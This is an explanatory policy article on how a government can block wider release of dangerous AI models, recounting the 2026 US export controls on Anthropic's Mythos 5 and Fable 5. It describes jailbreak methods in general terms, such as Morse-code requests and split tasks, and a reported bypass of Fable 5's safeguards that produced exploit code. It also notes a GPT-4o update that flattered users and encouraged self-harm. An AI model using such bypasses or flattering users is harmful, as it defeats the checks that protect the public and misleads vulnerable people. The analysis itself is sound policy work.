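# How a government can block an AI developer from widening access to a dangerous model

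## What it means to widen access to a model, and where a state can step in

After a company trains an AI model, it decides who may use it. For most models this is a business decision. But a few have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm if misused, and governments have started to claim a say in who can use those models. The leading case comes from the United States in 2026. Federal officials opposed a plan by the developer Anthropic to give more organisations access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at breaking into software. In June they forced two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and two weeks after that they had a rival developer, OpenAI, limit the launch of GPT-5.6. All of these are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

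### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the file to themselves and sell hosted access. A customer sends a request over the internet to servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Some customers type into a chat window, while others connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, or API.

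Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can use safeguards against harmful ones. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes several. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests. Automatic classifiers check each answer as the model writes it and can pause it while a larger model reads the whole conversation. Flagged activity can also trigger an account review, which may reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows.

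A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the state of the science, gives examples such as writing a request in Morse code or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones. A narrow jailbreak works only in particular cases, whereas a universal one opens up a wide range of forbidden help. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that the realistic goal is to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to catch them quickly. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that standard because it was defending a model that the government had just forced offline. But the *International AI Safety Report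 2026* also finds that attacks on safeguards still succeed quite often, though less often than before. Because perfect safeguards are a long way off, the practical decision is how many successful jailbreaks to accept, and from which users.

### The steps by which access widens

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later scales resemble it. They mostly measure how much of the model outsiders receive. With a dangerous capability it matters at least as much who the outsiders are, and a cautious launch in 2026 goes through something like these steps:

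1. The developer's own staff use and test the model.
2. Government testers try it. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement in which federal agencies get up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before other partners do. The term means a model that the government finds to be above a classified threshold of cyber capability.
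3. Trusted partners get it. These are organisations that the developer lets in before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) opened the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, to eleven outside launch partners, Apple and Microsoft among them, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.
4. Paying customers get it through accounts, so the developer knows something about each of them and can cut off anyone who misuses the model.
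5. Members of the public can use it, typically through a chat service.
6. The developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it out of the developer's sight, as people do with Meta's Llama models and with R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Developers skip steps, and some models stop partway. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still limits that model to organisations the company has vetted.

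Access can also widen without much change in the number of users. A developer may loosen the safeguards for people it already serves, or offer the public a model with one kind of work blocked. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a broad launch of Fable 5 that blocked any cyber work useful for attack as well as defence. Vetted security teams get other Anthropic models with fewer blocks. Some customers now receive only the output of Mythos 5, through a security tool that runs the model in the background and returns a suggested patch or an alert. These customers cannot type instructions to the model. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. That seems right as long as customers scan only their own code, since an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws in somebody else's program.

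### What a developer can take back

A developer can switch off a hosted model, or replace it with an older version, within hours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not roll back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had published the model's weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month.

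Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open-weight models. The point is more persuasive because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself. After publication, the developer cannot see who uses the model, make anyone install a fix, or stop users from retraining it to remove the safeguards. Websites that host the file can delete it, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The framework also lists benefits of publication: outside researchers can audit the model, and defenders can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a supplier. If a government fears a particular capability, it can act usefully only before the weights are published.

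Theft of a model would have the same effect as publication, even though no one had decided to publish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Hosted access is also less reversible than it looks. Switching off a model stops further use, but users keep what they have already learned from it, such as the details of a software flaw. People the developer hasn't approved may also gain access. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted launch.

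### Why it matters who gets the model first

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the software's owner never intended. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that uses the flaw, and a patch is the repair. Attackers and defenders both start by finding a vulnerability. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it. A criminal who found the same flaw could have used it to crash firewalls that run OpenBSD. Safeguards have trouble telling attackers from defenders because both ask the model to read code and look for mistakes.

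After finding a flaw, an attacker only has to write an exploit and use it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, tell the maintainer, and wait for a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats this as a race that the attacker wins whenever both sides have equal tools, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. Defenders have traditionally offset this disadvantage through responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and keeps quiet until a patch exists. The practice works as long as attackers do not already know the flaw, maintainers patch it before anyone else finds it, and users install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit. All of these conditions are harder to meet when AI makes flaws easier to find. If a developer gives everyone the model on the same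 day, attackers keep their advantage, whereas a period in which only defenders have it gives them some extra time.

This argument rests on a model of the race, but an experiment points the same way. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an AI attacker against an AI defender on flaws that were not public. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. The rounds formed continuing sessions in which the attacker read the defender's patches and adapted, so the score does not measure how often patches fail in general. It does suggest that AI is better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Anthropic's partners met a similar problem at scale. By June 2026 they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was checking, disclosing and patching them. Defenders also lose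 some of their head start when they publish flaws. Attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, but, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out, they could see every vulnerability that the partner firms published.

Researchers call the policy of favouring defenders "differential access". *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes tightening access as risk rises. Developers would promote weaker capabilities widely, manage access to stronger ones, and deny the strongest to all but a few defenders. Those few would still get access because attackers may steal a model, build their own, or use published weights from just behind the frontier. Defenders without comparable tools would then be worse off than before.

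When access to a model is limited, someone has to choose which defenders get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the developers' selective programmes as a new centre of power in the industry. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a small closed circle leaves defence dependent on one vendor's private choices. It favours a programme like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks identities and has admitted thousands of individual defenders. A state that blocks a wider launch takes over part of this choice, because it shuts out any attackers in the next group of users and all the defenders in that group too.

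### The state's levers

Governments have several ways to intervene, some of them in use and some only on paper:

- In a request, officials ask the developer to delay or narrow a launch and have no legal order behind them.
- In a pre-launch review, government experts test the model before the developer offers it more widely.
- A licence requirement forbids a transaction until an agency approves it, which is how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses, regulates sales abroad.
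- With an emergency order, a president or minister uses powers that the legislature has set aside for crises.
- Contract pressure uses the government's weight as a customer, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026.
- With a priority claim on computing capacity, the government makes a company serve official needs first, which leaves fewer servers for everyone else.
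- A statute that permits recall gives an agency express power to take a model off the market, on conditions that the legislature sets.

A government could require approval before a model is launched, as early as training. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, draw on the licensing of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and consider checkpoints at training, API access and the publication of weights.

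A request differs sharply from an order on paper, but the difference is less clear in practice. Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which described its limited launch as voluntary, with Anthropic, which had no choice. But while OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies involved. Critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argue that a request means something different once the government has forced a competitor's models offline. They use "de facto licensing" to mean a system that is voluntary on paper but in which developers do not launch without government consent.

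### Three aims behind a block

Officials who want to stop a launch may be trying to keep the capability from attackers, to keep it from foreigners, or to keep enough of it for the government's own use. People often lump these aims together as "national security", although they call for different measures.

If the concern is attackers, a user's nationality matters less than vetting, security and safeguards. A well-run hospital abroad may be a safer recipient than a careless company at home. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing followed this logic, adding about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

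A rule against foreigners instead sorts people by nationality. By Anthropic's account, the June order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic could comply only by switching the two models off for all customers. Taken literally, such a rule denies access to an allied country's power company while allowing it to an American criminal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers those allies, whose defenders may lose a tool because of another state's export decision while their adversaries attack with equivalent ones.

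In the spring, the White House opposed expanding access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to The Next Web, which cited an anonymous official's remarks to Bloomberg. The White House objected to the risk of misuse, and also said Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve that many organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model, which the National Security Agency was already using. Better safeguards would not address the shortage of computing power, though more servers might resolve it.

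### What people disagree about

Even some AI developers have supported the idea that a state may sometimes stop a launch. Anthropic attacked the June order but endorsed the idea in the same statement, provided that a statute lays down a fair and transparent process. OpenAI went along with the limits on GPT-5.6 but said that government control over access should not become the long-term default. How much power the state should have, and on what terms, remains unsettled.

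Most of the relevant law is unsettled. Lawyers dispute whether export controls reach a hosted model whose weights never leave the server, and how far emergency and procurement powers extend. They also dispute whether stopping a launch is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is made, which US courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, though no court has settled the matter. There are also unresolved factual disputes about how dangerous the restricted models were, who is competent to judge, and whether a block gives defenders time or takes away their best tool. The last question depends partly on how long a block can matter, and in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months.

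## How the US government restricted Anthropic's models, April to July 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026. About 50 organisations had access, and by the end of the month Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. Officials who opposed the plan could only object. About six weeks later, they used a legal order to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The April objection

The Wall Street Journal first reported the objection. According to AFP's summary, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, officials worried about security and about whether enough computing power would be left for the government's own use of the model.

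The government wanted that use to grow. The National Security Agency (NSA) already had Mythos, and agencies across the government were clamouring for it, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court after labelling the company a supply-chain risk, but it still ran Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, in highly sensitive systems, though on old terms and without the latest updates. White House staff were drafting guidance that would let other agencies get round the label. So the administration was trying to give more of its own people access to Mythos in the same weeks that it resisted adding more companies, and it had a practical reason to care about the queue.

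A hosted model runs on a limited number of specialised chips, and a long job, such as searching a large program for flaws, keeps some of them busy until it finishes. If too many customers start long jobs at once, everyone waits. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint". Neither side gave figures. The Next Web linked Anthropic's fundraising at the time to the need for enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, which suggests that supply was tighter than the spokesperson said. But in June Anthropic opened a model of the same class to the general public. Unless it had added a lot of capacity since April, it could hardly have done that if 70 extra organisations had been enough to crowd out the NSA. The worry was probably fair in general but overstated for 70 organisations.

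Anthropic could apparently have legally ignored the objection. Officials had told the company that they disagreed, but there is no sign that they had an order, a licence requirement or a statute behind them. Anthropic had other reasons to listen, because it wanted the Pentagon's label removed and the White House was working on a way around it. The spokesperson also mentioned "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organisations, so the company evidently saw the objection as negotiable.

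Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing was roughly twice the size of the April plan that the White House had opposed, so the objection at most delayed wider access by about a month. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, put the total at about 200 firms in early June. It isn't clear whether officials had dropped their objection by then or Anthropic went ahead without their agreement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes US concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

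### The launch of 9 June and the report from Amazon

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to everyone, and Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. When these blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model like this.

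The US government had access to Fable 5 before the public did. By Anthropic's account, government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, one person close to Anthropic later said that the government had approved the launch. Another said only that officials had raised no objection in several conversations. This weaker claim is more plausible, since the executive order gave nobody a formal power to approve a launch, and agencies had until August to set up the testing process it called for. However, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources said the government had made clear to Anthropic that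 this launch would be the first test case for the order.

Two days later, on Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the White House that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. A person familiar with Amazon's side told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

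Anthropic's description of what Amazon had found changed over the following weeks. On 12 June the company wrote that it had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known, and that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix it. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company maintained that weaker models could do the same. Its first account had left out the exploit code, the detail most likely to worry an official, but Anthropic may have known less on the first day, when, it said, the government had given it only verbal evidence.

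The government's account was much more alarming. Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic denied that anyone had exposed such abilities, but the officials who had to decide on 12 June believed the more alarming account. One of them told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the White House felt it had "proof".

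### What officials asked for and what Anthropic refused

Almost everything known about that Friday comes from anonymous sources who had a stake in how the day would look, but some events are undisputed. In the morning, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss the model, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent taking part remotely. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

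Officials and Anthropic disagree about how hard Amodei was to reach. Officials said that Anthropic told them he was at a wellness retreat, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic told Politico that the request came at around noon, that the company offered other executives in the meantime, and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. The dispute matters mainly because it fed the officials' complaint that Anthropic was not taking them seriously.

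On the calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and far less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded and urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and work with the government on a fix. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no promises. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The account so far comes mostly from the government's side, and the accounts differ from this point. A senior White House official said that the government turned to export controls only after "begging" the company for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without giving any details of the threat.

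Anthropic received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon, about four hours after Amodei's first call, so officials could well have spent hours trying to persuade him. Politico also describes a 24-hour effort to win over the company, which is harder to believe. Its own chronology shows officials first seeking Amodei on Friday, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first made contact that day. For much of those 24 hours, officials must have been talking to one another. The 90-minute deadline is compatible with several hours of calls, since an official could have announced it during one of them. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business about a *request* to pull the model within 90 minutes, which seems to conflict with the claim that nobody asked.

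The two sides disagree less on the central question than they seem to. Officials wanted Fable 5 offline that day, and Amodei did not agree to it. People close to Anthropic say the company never refused to fix anything, but they are answering a different charge. The officials' account of the shutdown request is therefore stronger. Anthropic has the stronger account of what evidence it received, because none of the officials who described the calls to Politico claimed to have given the company Amazon's findings in writing before the order arrived. A company might reasonably want to see a flaw described before it withdraws a product from all its users, though an official who has just heard from the NSA might just as reasonably not want to wait.

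Amodei's warnings made his position harder to defend. White House officials had heard him compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb and were baffled that he would not switch off a model with a known weakness. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made a similar point publicly the next day.

He also denied that the administration's earlier feuds with Anthropic influenced the decision. On the night of the order, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) had raised the possibility of political retribution. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that retribution was the only motive. The feuds may still have made officials quicker to resort to an order with Anthropic than with OpenAI.

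### The letter of 12 June

Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) printed its main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license", meaning permission for a particular transaction, before exporting the Mythos or Fable models to any destination or providing them to a "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and deemed exports, which are transfers of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats a deemed export as an export to that person's country. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

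This kind of document is called an "is informed" letter. It lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a stated transaction, without public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use here unprecedented because it extended export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Lutnick invoked a power over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and other experts doubted that it covers a model that users only access remotely.

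News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. An earlier Reuters report by Freifeld said he called that risk "unacceptable". The Bloomberg and Reuters accounts can both be accurate, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but did not give the facts that led him to find it. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern.

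The stated risk also fitted poorly with what officials were telling reporters. They talked about a jailbreak, which a user of any nationality could exploit. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports another reason from an administration official, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which could happen within weeks. These reasons imply different ways to end the restriction, because Anthropic could repair a jailbreak but could do nothing about the security of the government's systems. Sacks offered the simplest way, in which Anthropic would fix the problem, the government would lift the control, and Fable 5 would return.

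The main sentence of the letter did not bar Anthropic from serving American customers in the United States. But the order took effect immediately, and the company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address shows where a customer lives, not their citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check, since an American bank may have hundreds of foreign engineers using its connection. A mistake about any one of them could have brought penalties. So Anthropic switched both models off for everyone late that night, three days after the launch, and left its other models running. It said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

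Albergotti argued that if the ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees became general policy, frontier developers might be unable to build new models lawfully. Every major frontier developer relies on foreign researchers, who would lose access to its newest model.

### Two weeks of talks and the letter of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day from then on, and some went to the Commerce Department in person on 15 June. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

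The company also changed its negotiator. Tom Brown, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept his distance. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced the friction, and that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the government's security concerns. It was unclear what would satisfy those concerns. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) and requested answers by 26 June. They asked what criteria the department would use to withdraw the requirement, who would decide, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause before the order arrived.

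On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Brown. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he listed those partners in an annex. According to Semafor, the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to these institutions, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention any change for Fable 5.

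The first letter, two weeks earlier, had restricted access by nationality. Now access depended on the list, so a Chinese engineer at a company on the list could use Mythos 5, but an allied government that was not on it could not. Mythos 5 also came back before Fable 5, though it was the more dangerous model. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about unknown users, because Anthropic knew who all of the Mythos 5 users were, whereas almost anyone could open an account and use Fable 5.

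About 200 firms had been using Mythos before the shutdown, and the government's list restored access for roughly half that number. The foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting, and European officials were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. Under the wording of the first letter, an unlisted American firm whose users were all American had never needed a licence, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved group listed in the annex.

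Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also credited Anthropic with "significant progress" without saying what it was.

### The lifting on 30 June and what Anthropic promised

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The first and last letters were 18 days apart, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Users around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

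The model came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained on the behaviour described in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often, and Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8 for a while.

The letter of 30 June recorded three promises by Anthropic, which Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes from the copy that Reuters saw. Anthropic would look for and address security risks associated with the models, work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", and inform the government of any malicious activity.

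News reports disagree about one word in the first promise. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* for Bloomberg, quote a pledge to "proactively deter and address" risks. Reuters has "detect" instead, as does Asokan (2026), who quotes the same sentence in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Frenkel and Swanson, working from a copy that The New York Times had viewed, write "proactively detecting". "Detect" is almost certainly right. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because a company that promises to detect risks has to watch how people use its models, while a promise to deter them would have been vaguer and harder to check. Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity, so the two promises together make it a source of information for the government about its own customers.

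The second promise may matter most in the long run, since it covers future models, including their "releases". Anthropic gave details in its own announcement that day. It would give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It would also set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Officials had worried in April about getting enough computing power from Anthropic. By the end of June they had been promised some for testing, but not for day-to-day use by agencies such as the NSA.

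Anthropic presented all this as a continuation of earlier cooperation, and described the common standard it hoped to build with other developers as voluntary. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick reserved the department's right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The letter let the department decide whether that had happened. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick's public announcement, in which he wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law required such approval.

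### How officials later explained the process

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS and had joined some of the calls on 12 June, answered questions about the episode before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from them, and that this one had gone out without an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). That largely explains why only five to six hours passed between the first attempt to reach Amodei and a binding order with criminal penalties.

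Kessler would not confirm that Amazon had prompted the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This is awkward for the government if Anthropic's account is right, because the company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was reporting CAISI's opinion secondhand, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw. Still, it is unclear whose evaluation persuaded Lutnick on 12 June.

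The government had published no test for lifting the order, so Anthropic had to ask officials what would satisfy them. Meanwhile, its newest product was offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can have strong reasons to give way even if it is right about the technical question. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over the supply-chain label, but it complied with this order, protested in a blog post and negotiated. It never accepted that the jailbreak was serious, but it still built the extra filter, which now blocks some customers' harmless requests.

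The government kept some influence over Anthropic after the order ended. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone covered by the June letters. This put it roughly where it had been in April, when it was free to add partners over the White House's objection. Yet it wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government on returning the model to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. Kessler told the committee that other developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the executive order. By September Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

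## Three views on whether the state should be able to block a launch

The government withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, but observers still disagree about whether it should have been able to impose them. Some think the executive branch has to act as soon as a model looks dangerous, using whatever powers it already has. Others agree that the state needs a power to block a launch, but want Congress to define that power and courts to be able to check it. A third group wants the state to stay out of launch decisions and supervise the industry in some other way. Several well-known people have argued for more than one of these positions, sometimes within weeks.

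### Act now, with the powers that exist

David Sacks, the former AI czar who still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the fullest public case for the June order in a post on X the day after Lutnick signed it. He based his argument on other people's accounts of the dispute, presenting it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post.

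According to Sacks, the government asked for very little. It wanted Anthropic either to repair the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos or to withdraw the model. He wrote that the administration acted "reluctantly" when Amodei would do neither, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

He also argued that Anthropic was contradicting its own warnings. The company had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, he wrote. In a passage quoted by New Kerala (2026), he found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could then describe a jailbreak that made the weapon usable as not serious. This criticism is fair in that a developer that asks for special rules because its model is dangerous can hardly treat a hole in the safeguards as routine. But it holds only if the jailbreak gave access to the dangerous capability, and Anthropic said it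 led to a few minor bugs that weaker models could also find.

"Our hands were tied," a senior White House official told Politico, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. That explanation depended on Amodei's refusal, but two weeks later the government also stepped in with OpenAI, which had not refused anything. TheZvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes an Axios source who said the government did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. By late June, then, officials would intervene if a model was capable enough, even if its developer was cooperating.

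*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), sets out the legal case for blocking. Export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as machines, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials conclude that a jailbreak could give foreigners a cyber capability, the cautious course is to "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". On this reading, the June order used export controls as they were designed to be used, and Loveless calls the government's case persuasive.

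The advice rests on a comparison of two mistakes. If officials suspend a model and the jailbreak turns out to be trivial, the developer loses sales and customers lose a tool for a while, but the government can undo the order with a letter. If officials wait and the jailbreak turns out to be serious, attackers may already have working exploits that no later order can take back. A short pause may therefore be worthwhile even if officials think the serious case unlikely. But each extra day adds to the losses, and once experts have had time to examine the evidence, officials can no longer justify the order by saying that they do not know yet. So the argument supports a pause of a few days much better than an order "until further notice", like the one Lutnick signed.

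Supporters of quick action can also point to how slowly Congress moves. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published two days before the order, writes that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. A week after the order, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* saw little chance of Congress acting before the November midterm elections. Anyone who wants launches blocked only by statute has to explain who should act until Congress passes one.

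The weak part of Loveless's formula is the word "later", because nobody had set a date for settling the technical merits or named anyone to settle them. Loveless ends by asking who decides, on what evidence, and with what chance for the company to respond. Officials may also have had reasons they never gave the company. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If both accounts are right, Anthropic spent that Friday responding to only some of the government's reasons for acting.

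Few people outside the government have defended the customer-by-customer limits on GPT-5.6 that followed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the AI policy debate closely, said he had not seen "even a single person" defend them.

### Give the state the power, but write it into law

Amodei's essay came out on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 launched. Until then Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. He says it went no further because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed statute might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks had arrived. He now compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to be able to block or reverse a launch.

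The essay and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of the legislative framework that came with it, propose these rules:

- They would cover only models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The full framework from Anthropic has an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.
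- A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.
- If the assessment pointed to an unacceptable risk of one of these kinds, the government could block or deter deployment. Civil penalties would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.
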